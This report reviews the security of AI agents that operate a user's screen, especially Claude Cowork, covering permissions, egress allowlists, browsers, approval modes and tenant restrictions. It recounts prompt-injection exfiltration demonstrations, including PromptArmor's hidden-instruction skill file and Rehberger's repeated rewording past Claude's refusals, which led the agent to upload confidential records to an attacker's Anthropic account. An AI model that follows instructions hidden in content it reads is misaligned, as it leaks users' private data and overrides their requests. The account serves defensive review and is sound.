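# Security review of AI agents that operate a user's screen: data loss prevention, network segmentation and access control

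## How an AI agent operates a computer, and what an ordinary software review checks

A screen-operating agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. Many can also open and change files. Vendors call this "computer use". In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both offer it to software developers as a component. The chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also have modes that act outside the chat window, according to the University of Kansas' *AI Agents*, an advisory last updated in June 2026.

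Such an agent often works on an endpoint, a device that people work on, such as a laptop or desktop computer. Security teams treat endpoints as a separate category because each one holds files and saved logins and also connects to the internal network. An organisation that wants to approve an agent normally starts with its existing procedure for cloud software, in which the security team examines the vendor. That procedure covers much of the risk but leaves out most of what happens on the employee's device.

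### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and images and returns text, usually on the vendor's servers. It cannot move a pointer itself, so a separate program on the customer's side, the client, captures the screen, sends the picture to the model, receives a requested action and performs it. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Computer use tool* uses the term "agent loop" for the repetition of these steps without user input. According to *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025), the model combines each new picture with the task and its record of earlier steps before it reasons about what to do next.

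The model chooses each action from a fixed list. The August 2026 version of Anthropic's tool has 17 actions, including taking a screenshot, clicking at a pixel position, typing a string, scrolling, and zooming in on one region at full resolution.

Suppose a finance employee asks an agent to copy four quarterly totals from a spreadsheet on a laptop into a form on a grant funder's website. The spreadsheet is open, and the employee has already signed in to the site.

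1. **Instruction.** The client sends the employee's request to the AI vendor, together with the menu of actions. Only that text leaves the device, under the employee's or the organisation's account with the vendor.
2. **Screenshot.** The model has no picture of the screen yet, so it requests one. The client captures the display, using a permission that the employee or an administrator gave it in the operating system. The image takes in everything visible at that moment, including the titles of other browser tabs and any chat message that happens to pop up.
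3. **Upload.** The client sends the image to the model. The four totals have now left the device, along with every other row in view, and the form is still empty.
4. **Chosen action.** The model returns a request, for example a left click at a certain pixel position. Nothing leaves the device at this step.
5. **Click and keystrokes.** The client turns the request into mouse and keyboard input, using its permission to control other programs. The browser comes to the front and the first total appears in the form, on a page that the employee's login opened.
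6. **New screenshot.** The client captures and uploads the screen again, so that the model can check where the number landed. The loop repeats for the other three totals.
7. **Submission.** The model requests a click on the submit button, and the browser sends the figures to the funder under the employee's login. The same data has now gone to two outside organisations, and the funder's records name the employee as the sender. The client uploads one more screenshot, the model replies with a closing message instead of an action, and the loop ends.

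In practice, an agent often takes several actions between uploads. As of late 2026, Anthropic's models can return several actions in one batch, so a click, some typing and the final submission can all happen before the next upload. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a person to confirm important actions to place the check before each action in the batch. OpenAI recommends having its GPT-6 Astra model write a short script, which can contain loops and conditions, for the client to run.

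The same screenshot may be sent to the vendor more than once. Anthropic's sample code sends the whole conversation with every request, including earlier screenshots, until the developer's program removes them. OpenAI's sample code sends only the newest results and an identifier for the previous response. According to Anthropic's documentation, the customer stores the session record, while Anthropic processes images as they arrive and keeps request data under its general retention terms. OpenAI's examples switch off response storage, though the company notes that this does not remove every form of retention. How long the vendor keeps a screenshot therefore depends on the contract and settings, which an ordinary software review is well equipped to examine.

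### What the operating system permits

The client in the example needs the operating system's permission to capture the screen and produce clicks and keystrokes. If it opens the spreadsheet as a file instead of reading it off the screen, it also needs access to files.

On a Mac, screen recording and control of other programs require separate permissions. Users allow screen recording app by app, and Apple's *Control access to screen and system audio recording on Mac*, from the guide to macOS 27, notes that the app maker's terms and privacy policy govern whatever the app collects. The Accessibility permission covers control of other programs. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* warns that this permission also gives an app access to "your contacts, calendar, and other information".

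Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* describes two levels of file access. Since macOS 10.15, an app has needed the user's consent to read the Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders, iCloud Drive, and network volumes, which are shared folders on other machines. A wider setting, Full Disk Access, opens protected areas such as Mail, Messages, Safari data and system logs. Tenable's *2.6.2.1 Audit Full Disk Access for Applications*, a configuration audit guide, recommends granting it only to apps from verified developers with a real operational need, such as makers of security monitoring tools.

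Windows has fewer permission settings that restrict which programs can control the keyboard and mouse. A program can insert keystrokes and clicks through the SendInput system function. According to Microsoft's documentation, the receiving application must have an equal or lower "integrity level", which is Windows' ranking of running programs by trust level. An agent that an employee starts in the normal way can therefore control that employee's mail program, browser and spreadsheet, but not a window that runs with administrator rights. Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through user transparency and consent* (February 2026) set out a plan for phone-style prompts that would let users grant or refuse each app access to files, the camera and the microphone, and withdraw that permission later.

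An agent needs much the same broad permissions that assistive programs have long needed, though for a different purpose. A screen reader is of little use to a blind user unless it can read every application and press every button. Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Assistive Technologies*, an older page for developers, explains that assistive programs have to cross the boundaries between running programs, and even reach programs with a higher integrity level than their own.

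An agent can also combine permissions to reach data it can't access directly. If it has no file access but controls the screen and keyboard, it can open a document in a spreadsheet program that does have access, then read the contents from a screenshot. Apple requires consent for accessibility and automation features "to help ensure that they don't circumvent other protections". Once given, that consent also covers documents that appear on the screen later.

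### The ordinary review of cloud software

Software as a service (SaaS) runs on the vendor's servers, and customers use it over the internet, usually in a browser. Because the customer's data is stored on those servers, the customer's security team reviews the vendor before the purchase. American universities publish their review procedures, so the process is easy to follow.

An ordinary software review begins with the data the software will handle. Under the University of Virginia's *Submitting Vendors for Security Review*, a cloud vendor needs a review if it handles highly sensitive data, such as social security numbers or health information, or provides a service critical to the university's operation. The University of Michigan's *Include IT Security and Privacy in Your Vendor Contract* bases the amount of work on how the data is classified. Low-sensitivity data needs no security review,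 while for moderately sensitive data, departments should try to get the vendor to sign a data security agreement.

The vendor then fills in a questionnaire. Universities commonly use the HECVAT, which is at version 4.1.6 as of late 2026 (EDUCAUSE, *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*). Under the scoring method in EDUCAUSE's *How to Use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*, the reviewer compares each answer with a preset acceptable one, weights the question by its importance, and can mark any question as non-negotiable. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Level 1* (2026) is a yes-or-no questionnaire for cloud services in general, and its version 4.1 came out in January.

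Vendors answer the questionnaires themselves, so reviewers also ask for an auditor's report, usually on SOC 2, a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Ohio University's *Third-party vendor management standard*, revised in May 2025, lists the five SOC 2 criteria as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Virginia asks for a Type II report, which covers how well the vendor's controls worked over a period of months. The report must be less than six months old, or come with a letter confirming that nothing significant has changed since.

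The University of Memphis' *Third-Party Vendor Data Security & Privacy Review* (2025), a template from December 2025, gives a good idea of the full range. In its eleven sections the vendor describes, among much else:

- how it encrypts data in storage and in transit, and who manages the keys
- how long it retains data
- whether it supports single sign-on, which lets employees use one organisational login for many services
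- which events it logs, and how soon it would report a breach
- how it returns or destroys the data when the contract ends

Ohio's reviewers also look at who owns the data, where it is located, which subcontractors the vendor uses and how the vendor responds to legal requests for data. The UK government guidance *Securing SaaS tools for your organisation* gives the customer duties too, including carrying out a data protection impact assessment and choosing a tool with an audit trail of when someone used, amended or deleted information.

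An ordinary software review assumes that the vendor holds only the data users send it, by uploading a file or filling in a field. A reviewer who knows what kind of data users will send and how well the vendor protects it can estimate the exposure fairly well. UT Austin sorts products by whether the vendor has access to university data. If it does, the vendor completes a questionnaire. If no outside party can reach the data, the product counts as an "application" and may need an architecture review or a penetration test. A screen-operating agent has features of both, because a program with broad powers runs on the device while a vendor receives a stream of pictures from it.

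The newer questionnaires do cover AI. Version 4 of the HECVAT added questions on it, and the Memphis template has a section on training data, prompt handling, opt-outs and human oversight. These questions are sensible, but they mostly concern what the vendor does with data after receiving it. None of the template's eleven sections directly covers what the software can read or operate on an employee's own computer, although a careful reviewer might work this out from the requested data flow diagram.

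### Where the assumption fails

An ordinary software review fails most obviously on screenshots. An employee using a SaaS product picks the file to upload, but the client in an agent loop uploads whatever is on display, which nobody has classified in advance. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a help page for its desktop agent, warns users that Claude can see anything visible on the screen, including other people's private information. This is a problem for a review that depends on data classification, as Michigan's does. The four totals might count as low-sensitivity data, but the deployment should be classified according to the most sensitive thing likely to be on the screen while the agent runs.

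An agent with file access can expose more than what is on the screen. It can open a document that the employee has not looked at for years, and the parts it reads go to the model. On a Mac, consent to file access can extend to network volumes, so the agent may be able to reach a department's shared drive. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, distinguishes what an agent can know, which depends on how it is designed to observe the computer, from what it can cause, which depends on how it is designed to execute actions. A vendor questionnaire touches on what the vendor comes to know but hardly covers what the agent can cause, such as a deleted folder or an altered record, which can happen without an attacker. The Kansas advisory points out that a chatbot's mistake is a wrong answer, whereas an agent can act on its mistake.

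Single sign-on and multi-factor authentication control how an employee gets into the AI vendor's service, but they do little to control the agent's access to the payroll system, mailbox and funder's website where the employee's browser is already signed in. In the case Jones and colleagues treat as typical, the agent works inside a trusted user session, with the cookies that keep the user logged in and no fresh login between tasks. The agent then acts with all of the user's privileges, and the services it uses cannot reliably distinguish its actions from the user's. The kind of audit trail the UK guidance recommends would still exist, but would show the employee's name against every entry. If no session is open, a developer can put a username and password into the agent's instructions, but this also sends them to the model. Anthropic documents this method and cautions that letting an agent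 work in a logged-in account raises the risk of harm from hostile content.

Hostile content can cause prompt injection, in which text or images that the agent reads make it follow someone else's instructions. This works because the user's request and the content of a web page reach the model through the same channel, and the model has to determine which to follow. In the finance example, a comment in the spreadsheet or a line on the funder's page might contain an instruction to paste the neighbouring salary sheet into a feedback box. The instruction can also be inside an image, where filters that inspect only text will miss it. Success rates depend on the model and its safeguards, but Anthropic warns that Claude will in some circumstances "follow commands found in content even when they conflict with your instructions". OpenAI tells developers to treat everything on the screen as untrusted.

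Prompt injection is awkward for a reviewer because the attacker doesn't have to break into the vendor. Jones and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot touch the agent's platform or the model and can only place content where the agent will read it. Such an attack could happen even if every statement in the vendor's SOC 2 report were true. They also report that hostile content could lead agents to skip asking the user for confirmation. They tested mainly on OpenAI's Operator, a 2025 product, and kept the details of the other systems confidential, so the paper is better evidence that the weakness exists than of how common it is in the agents of late 2026.

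### Controls on the device, the accounts and the network

The customer's own controls have to cover much of what the vendor review misses. Security teams set up most of these controls for other reasons before agents came into use.

Organisations use mobile device management (MDM) to set and enforce settings on their devices, including laptops. Apple, for instance, advises organisations to use it to enforce disk encryption. MDM matters for an agent because an organisation can use it to control which programs employees may install and, for some permissions, whether employees can choose for themselves.

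Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records what programs do on a device and lets security staff detect and stop attacks. It flags suspicious behaviour, such as an unknown program reading thousands of files. It may miss an agent that an attacker has misled, because the agent may do nothing more unusual than open a browser and type.

Data loss prevention (DLP) software recognises sensitive data, for example by the format of a card number or a label on the document, and logs, warns about or blocks its movement to places where it should not go. In the finance example, it would have to watch both the upload of the screenshot and the typing into the form. OpenAI's guidance supports counting the typing as a movement of data, since it treats typing sensitive information into a form as transmission.

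Access control is the set of rules on which person, program or account may read or change what. Its guiding principle is least privilege, giving an account only the access its task requires. An agent that uses the employee's session violates this principle, because copying four numbers requires only one spreadsheet and one web form, while the employee's account gives access to much more.

Network segmentation divides a network so that a device in one part can reach only the systems it needs in the others. If the finance laptop cannot reach the personnel database, an agent on that laptop cannot reach it over the network either, even if it is following instructions from a web page. Segmentation controls traffic inside the organisation, while egress control limits which outside destinations a program or device may send data to, often through an allowlist. With a cloud-hosted model, the allowlist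 has to include the AI vendor's servers because the loop stops without them, so the screenshots leave through a connection the organisation has approved.

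## Claude Cowork and the different places it runs

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. The user describes a result, such as an expense report made from a folder of receipts, and Claude works through the steps with files, code, websites and other programs. Anthropic's *Release notes* date the first preview, for Macs only, to 12 January 2026, and general availability on macOS and Windows to 9 April. Different parts of Cowork run in different places, each with its own security boundary, a limit the surrounding system enforces on what a program can reach. A single task can cross several of these boundaries, and some are much stricter than others.

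Anthropic sells Cowork to individuals on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans and to organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans, with different default settings. It is also merging Cowork with its ordinary chatbot into a "unified experience". Enterprise customers got general access to this on 23 October 2026, when Anthropic published *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise*. For Team customers, it turns on by default on 1 December 2026 unless an owner, the organisation's top administrator, keeps it off, according to Anthropic's *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience*.

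### The cloud session

Cowork's first version ran on the user's computer. In July 2026 Anthropic began running sessions on its own servers, so work continues after the user closes the laptop. Cloud sessions are on by default for Team plans, while Enterprise owners have to enable them.

In a cloud session, the agent loop and any code that Claude writes run in a sandbox on Anthropic's infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, each session has its own sandbox and shares no state with other sessions or customers. The sandbox cannot reach private or internal addresses, so code running there can't probe file servers on the customer's internal network.

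Traffic from the sandbox to the internet must go through a proxy, a relay server that passes requests only to permitted destinations. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so malicious code that took over the whole sandbox still could not change the proxy's rules. The code would also find few credentials worth stealing, because the sandbox holds only tokens for the current session, which expire within hours. Claude reaches services such as Gmail and Slack through "connectors", and Anthropic's servers make those calls without passing the login tokens to the sandbox.

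When the session needs a file or browser on the employee's computer, it sends a request through Anthropic to the Claude Desktop app on that machine. The app can open files only in folders the employee has connected, and Anthropic checks each request against the employee's permissions before running it. If the app is offline, the session can't reach the computer. Anthropic's servers process whatever the app opens. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* advises users whose organisation manages their computer to review the access they have granted, since a cloud session can reach any local folder they connect.

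How long the sandbox lasts depends on the version. The architecture overview describes a sandbox that Anthropic destroys when the session ends. In the unified experience, each chat that needs a sandbox gets its own VM. Anthropic stops the VM after a few idle minutes and saves its disk as an encrypted snapshot. The environment expires 30 days after its creation, so working files in it may last that long.

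On Team plans, the unified experience depends on the "Cloud code execution and file creation" setting. It works even when "Run Cowork in the cloud" and the main Cowork switch are both off. An owner who turned Cowork off to keep agents out may therefore find that employees can still start agentic work in Anthropic's cloud.

### The local session

A local session runs on the employee's device and has two parts. The agent loop runs as a native program. It handles the conversation, reads and writes files in connected folders, and runs any local MCP servers, which are small programs on the device that provide tools to the model. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect a model to outside tools and data. Commands and code that Claude writes run separately in a Linux VM, isolated by Apple's virtualisation framework on a Mac and by Microsoft's Hyper-V on Windows.

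InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic chose a full VM because Cowork's intended users are less likely to be able to judge whether a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) is safe. The VM filters its own network traffic and restricts the requests its programs can make to the operating system. It doesn't enclose the whole agent, so if the VM fails to start, Claude loses only code execution and can still use its file and web tools. The agent loop relies on permission checks within the Claude app, a weaker barrier than a separate operating system. When researchers demonstrated file theft from Cowork in January 2026, it had only local sessions.

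Local sessions are becoming less common. On individual plans, they remain only for tasks that users started on their own computers before 6 October 2026. Team and Enterprise plans still offer them, but Anthropic will retire the separate Cowork option on Team plans on 1 February 2027. It will then move the remaining users to the unified experience, where longer tasks run in the cloud. A Team organisation that approved Cowork because code ran on its own laptops should repeat its security review before that date.

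The VM protects the laptop from the code Claude runs, but it also limits what the security team can monitor with EDR sensors. These sensors normally watch programs through the device's operating system, and the VM has its own. A sensor on the host, the laptop's main system, can therefore detect that the VM is running but can't observe the individual commands inside it. The architecture overview tells organisations whose compliance depends on endpoint visibility to consider this before adopting Cowork.

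Anthropic has since added a partial remedy. Its page for Team and Enterprise plans describes a beta in which administrators can run their own EDR sensor inside the VM on macOS and Windows, which reports to the security team's existing console. Anthropic notes that this doesn't cover cloud sessions. Those run on machines the customer doesn't own, so a sensor on an employee's device can't record them. Owners can stream records of tool calls, file access and approvals to their monitoring systems, but these come from the product under review, not from an independent sensor.

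### One task in five steps

The finance employee from the earlier example now asks Claude to complete a whole quarterly grant report. The organisation is on a Team plan with the unified experience and has turned on computer use.

Claude opens the budget workbook in a connected folder. The desktop app reads the file on the laptop, and the contents go to the cloud session. Claude then writes a short script to add up spending by quarter and runs it in the sandbox. If the script tried to send the totals to an unknown website, the proxy would check the destination against the organisation's policy.

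Next, Claude fetches the funder's public page of reporting rules from an address the employee pasted into the chat. Anthropic's servers retrieve the page with a separate web fetch tool, so the request doesn't come from the script's sandbox. Claude then works on the form in the employee's Chrome browser, where the employee has already signed in to the funder's site. Finally, Claude marks the report as filed in a records program on the laptop. That program has no connector, so Claude operates it by taking screenshots and clicking.

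| Step | Where it runs | What permits or limits it | Does the organisation's egress setting cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the workbook | The desktop app opens it on the laptop; in a cloud session, Anthropic's servers process the contents | Connected folders and the employee's permissions | No; the contents travel over the app's link to Anthropic |
| Run the script | Anthropic's sandbox, or a VM on the laptop in a local session | Isolation of the sandbox or VM | Yes |
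| Fetch the rules page | Anthropic's servers | Only search results and addresses the user has shared; the approval mode | No |
| Complete the form | The employee's Chrome browser, with the employee's logins | Site prompts, the organisation's site lists and the approval mode | No |
| Click in the records program | The laptop's desktop, with no sandbox | The owner's switch, a prompt for each application and the application lists | No; the program uses the laptop's own connection |

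The employee sees all five steps as one conversation. A security team that tested only the script would conclude that Cowork runs in strong isolation with filtered network access, and would be wrong about the other four steps.

In a local session, the script would run in the VM on the laptop, but the last step would not be possible. On business plans, computer use doesn't work in tasks that employees start with the older "Cowork" option. As of December 2026, an organisation that wants computer use must therefore accept the unified experience, which runs longer tasks in Anthropic's cloud.

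### What the egress setting leaves out

The setting has four levels in the unified experience: no access, package managers only (services for downloading software libraries), a custom list of domains, or all domains. Enterprise organisations start with no access. In Cowork, Claude reads the setting when a session begins, so if an administrator removes a domain during an incident, sessions already running can still reach it.

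The setting governs internet access only for the code that Claude runs, so Claude can still go online when an administrator chooses "no access". Anthropic says the setting doesn't cover web fetch, web search or MCP connections, including Claude in Chrome. With the setting at its strictest, Claude could still perform every step in the table, because the script needs no internet connection and the other steps don't depend on the setting.

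A program that can request any web address can leak data by writing it into the address, because the site's owner can read every address that visitors request. Web fetch makes this harder by accepting only search results and addresses that the user has shared. Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether the egress setting covers web fetch in local sessions. The architecture overview includes these fetches in the native agent loop and describes the setting as applying there. Reviewers should rely on the newer page for Team and Enterprise plans, according to which web fetch runs on Anthropic's servers and the setting doesn't apply.

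An administrator has to close the remaining routes separately. Owners can turn off web search and Claude in Chrome for the whole organisation and block individual connectors. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a security vendor's guide last updated on 14 September, recommends turning both of Claude's browsers off or restricting them to five to ten trusted domains. It also recommends blocking connector tools that send or change things without a specific reason to allow them.

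Partial blocking is less effective because Claude can fall back on other tools. It uses a connector if one exists, then a browser, and finally the screen. If an administrator blocks only the Slack connector, Claude may open Slack in a browser or in the Slack desktop application, where the controls are weaker.

Device management (MDM) policy doesn't reach the sandbox of a cloud session, but it still governs the Claude Desktop app and therefore what the session can reach through the app. For example, one MDM setting disables local MCP servers, so a cloud session can't use them to get around the folder limits. Harmonic Security's warning that MDM policy doesn't reach cloud sessions is therefore right only about the sandbox.

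### Two browsers

Claude can use either the desktop app's built-in browser or the employee's own Chrome, which it controls through an extension called Claude in Chrome. The built-in browser starts without the employee's logins. In Chrome, Claude works with the accounts already signed in, on any site that the site controls don't block.

The difference narrows when employees sign in to sites directly in the built-in browser or import cookies from another browser, including those that keep them signed in. According to Anthropic, cookie import is on by default on Team and Enterprise plans. If an owner turns it off, cookies already imported remain until they expire or the employee clears them.

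Both browsers are on by default on Team plans, and on Enterprise plans unless the organisation had already turned them off. Harmonic Security dates the Enterprise change to 10 September 2026 and advises administrators to check the live setting, since Anthropic does not notify users. Turning off one browser often doesn't stop Claude from browsing, because if the preferred browser is offline and the employee asked for a browser in general, Claude mentions this and continues in the other.

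Organisations can manage both browsers with a single site allowlist and blocklist. Anthropic says Claude also asks before it acts on a new site and needs approval for every action on some sites. However, the built-in blocking is narrow. Harmonic Security found in September that Anthropic blocked only adult content and known pirated sites by category, while banks and cryptocurrency exchanges triggered only a prompt and internal tools were not blocked.

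Browser traffic comes from the employee's machine, so if the laptop can open an internal personnel database in Chrome, Claude may be able to open it there too, even though the agent loop runs on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's promise that a cloud session has no access to the customer's network by default holds for the sandbox, but not necessarily for the browser. Network segmentation therefore has to account for where the laptop sits on the network, and the organisation should add sensitive internal sites to the blocklist.

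### Clicking in desktop applications

According to Anthropic's current page for its Team and Enterprise plans, computer use works in the unified experience once an owner turns it on. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Brings Claude Computer Use to Business Plans*, reported that Anthropic's release notes of 20 November put the feature into beta on both plans, with a gradual rollout. Two other Anthropic pages still give the earlier restriction, which was correct until late November. The help page on computer use includes a line saying that Team and Enterprise plans lack it, and the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, limits it to Pro and Max.

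It is off by default. Enterprise owners can restrict it to certain roles, while on Team plans it applies to everyone. Anthropic excludes some organisations, including those that have a HIPAA-ready setup for health data, use the settings for US student records law, or manage their own encryption keys.

Anthropic's safety guidance explains this caution: "Computer use has no sandbox between Claude and your applications." When Claude clicks in the employee's mail program, it acts on real messages. Instead of a sandbox, Anthropic relies mainly on permission for each application. Claude asks before it uses an application for the first time, and Anthropic blocks investment, trading and cryptocurrency applications by default. Users can add others to a blocklist, and on business plans administrators can set allowlists and blocklists for everyone.

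These lists apply only to applications and, according to Faisal, don't cover websites, Claude in Chrome or remote desktops. For example, an administrator who blocks a password manager's desktop application has to block its website separately. A remote desktop shows another computer's screen, so approving the program that displays it could expose everything open on that computer. IT teams can also use MDM to keep computer use off particular devices, but Anthropic warns that someone who can change the app or the computer's settings can get around this. The restriction works best where employees don't have administrator rights.

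Permission for one application can also have effects in another. In Anthropic's example, a link that Claude clicks in an email program may open in Chrome, even though the user never gave Claude permission to use Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it can't stop the link from opening. This may cause harm, since some links confirm a subscription or approve a request as soon as they open.

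Some applications give Claude access to nearly everything else. Claude Code, which uses the same computer use engine as the desktop app, shows a warning before a user approves a terminal, because that approval is equivalent to giving Claude a command line. It also warns that approving Finder, the Mac's file manager, lets Claude read or write any file. Claude Code only lets Claude view browsers and trading platforms, and only lets it click in terminals. An employee can still approve Finder, and a security team can't tell from the prompt whether the employee understood the warning.

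The protections against deleting a file depend on whether Claude uses Cowork's file tools or Finder. Suppose Claude tries to delete an old budget file. With Cowork's file tools, it can reach the file only in a connected folder and must ask for explicit permission before deleting it permanently. Through Finder, Claude can reach files outside the connected folders, and Anthropic states that deletion protection doesn't cover computer use, so the employee might lose the file without a deletion prompt from Cowork.

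Screenshots are just as broad, because permission covers a whole application. An employee who approves the mail program for one message also exposes the rest of the visible inbox. On macOS 15 or later, Claude normally works in background windows and asks the first time a session needs the full screen. Claude Code hides other applications while Claude works and leaves its own terminal window out of the screenshots. It also shrinks each screenshot, from 3456 by 2234 pixels to about 1372 by 887 on a 16-inch MacBook Pro. Shrinking doesn't make the image private, because Claude still has to read the text.

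Anthropic saves these screenshots with the chat, according to Faisal. The automated check that reviews Claude's actions can also access the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of the check. A reviewer should ask how long Anthropic keeps each copy, since deleting the chat may not remove the one in that record.

### Approval modes

The approval mode determines when Claude stops to ask the employee. In Manual mode, Claude pauses for approval, although connector tools the employee has set to "Always allow" can run without a prompt. In Auto mode, an automated check looks for actions such as data theft and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the employee, and after repeated blocks it returns to asking about each step. Skip mode removes the questions and the automated check, except that Claude still asks before using connector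 tools set to "Always ask". The message box in the unified experience offers Auto and Manual, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*.

As of late 2026, Auto is becoming the default on Team plans. Enterprise tasks still start in Manual, except in the Cowork side panel in Chrome, where new tasks start in Auto. This is an odd place for the looser default, because the panel gives Claude access to pages the employee is logged in to. Owners can change the starting mode or remove Auto, but if they leave it available, employees can switch to it during any session.

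Business plans are stricter about connectors. A setting that lets employees permanently approve tools that can change data is off by default, and while it is off, Claude ignores any such approvals saved earlier. This matters most in Auto mode, where a tool that an employee has set to "Always allow" runs without asking them and without the automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive.

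Approval modes offer less protection during computer use. Anthropic warns that Claude clicks and types without the permission checks that apply to other Cowork tools, so the employee's main decision is whether to approve the application. The automated check reviews actions on the screen but can miss risky ones. Anthropic strongly advises against computer use with financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or applications containing other people's personal data, which would exclude much of the work in a finance or personnel office.

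## The January 2026 demonstration of file theft from Claude Cowork

Two days after Anthropic launched Cowork, the security company PromptArmor showed that a document with hidden instructions could make the agent send a user's confidential file to a stranger. The file left through a connection that the sandbox had to allow for Cowork to work. Anthropic has since changed the sandbox to block that route. The underlying problem is harder to fix because an attacker can be a customer of the same approved service as the victim.

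### What PromptArmor showed

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that Cowork was available at launch only to subscribers to the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month. The code Claude wrote could connect only to a short list of domains.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a test with a folder of confidential property records. The tester, playing an ordinary user, connected the folder to Cowork and uploaded a Word document that appeared to be a "skill", a file of instructions for Claude on how to do a particular kind of task. People often share skills online. The document also contained instructions hidden from readers. The tester then asked Claude to analyse the records using the skill.

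Claude followed the hidden instructions and uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account. The document containing those instructions also supplied an API key for that account, a code that identifies a customer's program to Anthropic. The loan estimate contained financial figures and partial social security numbers, and the attacker could then ask Claude questions about it.

The user had connected a folder, uploaded a document and requested an analysis, all normal uses of the product. Cowork never asked the user to approve the upload.

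PromptArmor ran this test on Claude Haiku, a small model. In a second test, the more resistant Opus 4.5 sent customer records to an outside account after a user uploaded a malicious integration guide. PromptArmor staged both tests and gave no success rate, so they show that the theft was possible but not how often it would work. The company sells monitoring of AI vendors and gains from publicity about such flaws, but Anthropic later described the same mechanism itself.

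### The report from October 2025

The security researcher Johann Rehberger found the weakness before Cowork existed. *Claude Pirate*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, is about the sandbox in which the Claude chatbot runs code. By default, that sandbox could reach "package managers only", but the first domain on the permitted list was Anthropic's own API, through which customers' programs use Claude. Rehberger used the API to send a user's latest chat conversation to a different Anthropic account. Claude refused many of the early attempts as suspicious, but Rehberger eventually found a version that worked more reliably.

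Rehberger reported this to Anthropic on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, saying it considered the matter a model safety issue. On 30 October it confirmed that such reports were in scope and that it should not have closed this one.

If the problem is classified as one of model behaviour, the vendor's remedy is to train the model to refuse such instructions. Rehberger argued that the sandbox's default network settings were themselves a security flaw, and suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. When Anthropic launched Cowork eleven weeks later, the same route was still open.

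### Why the allowlist let the file through

An egress allowlist normally checks the domain a program tries to contact. This works well when one trusted organisation controls everything at that domain, but poorly for a service that anyone can join, because every customer sends data to the same domain and the key in the request determines whose account receives it. Cowork's filter let the request through because its destination was Anthropic's API.

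Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, concludes that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant". Approving a domain approves everything a program can do there. Anthropic had approved its own domain so that Cowork could reach the model, but the entry also permitted file uploads to any Anthropic account.

Many other services have this property. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) lists software package registries, code-hosting sites, online forms and cloud storage, all of which accept content from people the organisation doesn't know. A broad allowlist entry for a cloud provider is especially risky because it can cover a server that an attacker rents from that provider. PromptArmor recommends approving the exact address a task needs and checking whether an outsider could receive data there through their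 own account.

This matters for Cowork's "package managers only" setting because the permitted services include npm, PyPI and GitHub, where users can publish as well as download. A program could still send data out through those sites unless the sandbox's proxy also restricts what it may do there. Rehberger had raised the same concern about the other domains on the list.

Network monitoring would probably not have caught the theft either. Most internet traffic is encrypted with TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary websites, so a monitor that doesn't decrypt it usually shows the destination, time and amount of data, but not the API key or the file. Cowork also routinely sends file contents to Anthropic, so uploading a loan estimate to an attacker's account would look much like normal use.

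The customer's monitor can detect even less in cloud sessions, because an upload from a cloud sandbox never crosses the customer's network. The vendor's activity logs may not help much either. Anthropic warns that after malicious content has misled an agent into sending data out, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call".

### What Anthropic has fixed

Within days of the demonstration, Anthropic confirmed that it planned to update Cowork's VM (Apostol, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*). According to the May article, the updated VM has a proxy that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those that carry the token issued for that VM, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

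The change closely resembles what Rehberger proposed in October. Anthropic placed the check inside the VM because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other program that uses the API. Anthropic also noted that the established isolation software had worked, while the allowlist proxy it had built itself had failed.

As of late 2026, this fix covers the upload that PromptArmor demonstrated in Cowork's local VM. Cloud sessions use a different proxy, and Anthropic's architecture overview doesn't specify whether that proxy also rejects keys from other accounts. The May article doesn't report a matching change to the chatbot's sandbox, where Rehberger first found the problem. An organisation that allows network access from cloud sessions or the chatbot's sandbox should ask Anthropic to confirm in writing that the same check applies there.

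Researchers have since reported other weaknesses in the local version. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) describes a way to remove the VM's network limits on Windows, which Anthropic doesn't treat as a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer. Fadilpašić's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (2026) reports that Cowork could bypass its file access limits on Macs, and that Anthropic had only partially mitigated this by late July.

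### Tying traffic to the organisation's account

A customer can add a similar account check on its own network with tenant restrictions, which limit the network's users to approved customer organisations, or "tenants". According to Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions*, the customer's proxy adds the customer's Anthropic organisation ID to every request, and Anthropic refuses requests from accounts outside the approved organisations. The check also applies to API keys, so it would block an upload like the one in January if the request passed through the proxy.

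Harmonic Security recommends tenant restrictions mainly for a more common problem. An employee can switch from the managed account to a personal one on the same laptop, and the organisation's Cowork settings then no longer apply. Tenant restrictions block the personal account while the laptop is on the corporate network.

They leave several gaps:

- **Plans.** Only Enterprise plans and organisations that use Anthropic's developer console can set them up. Team plans can't.
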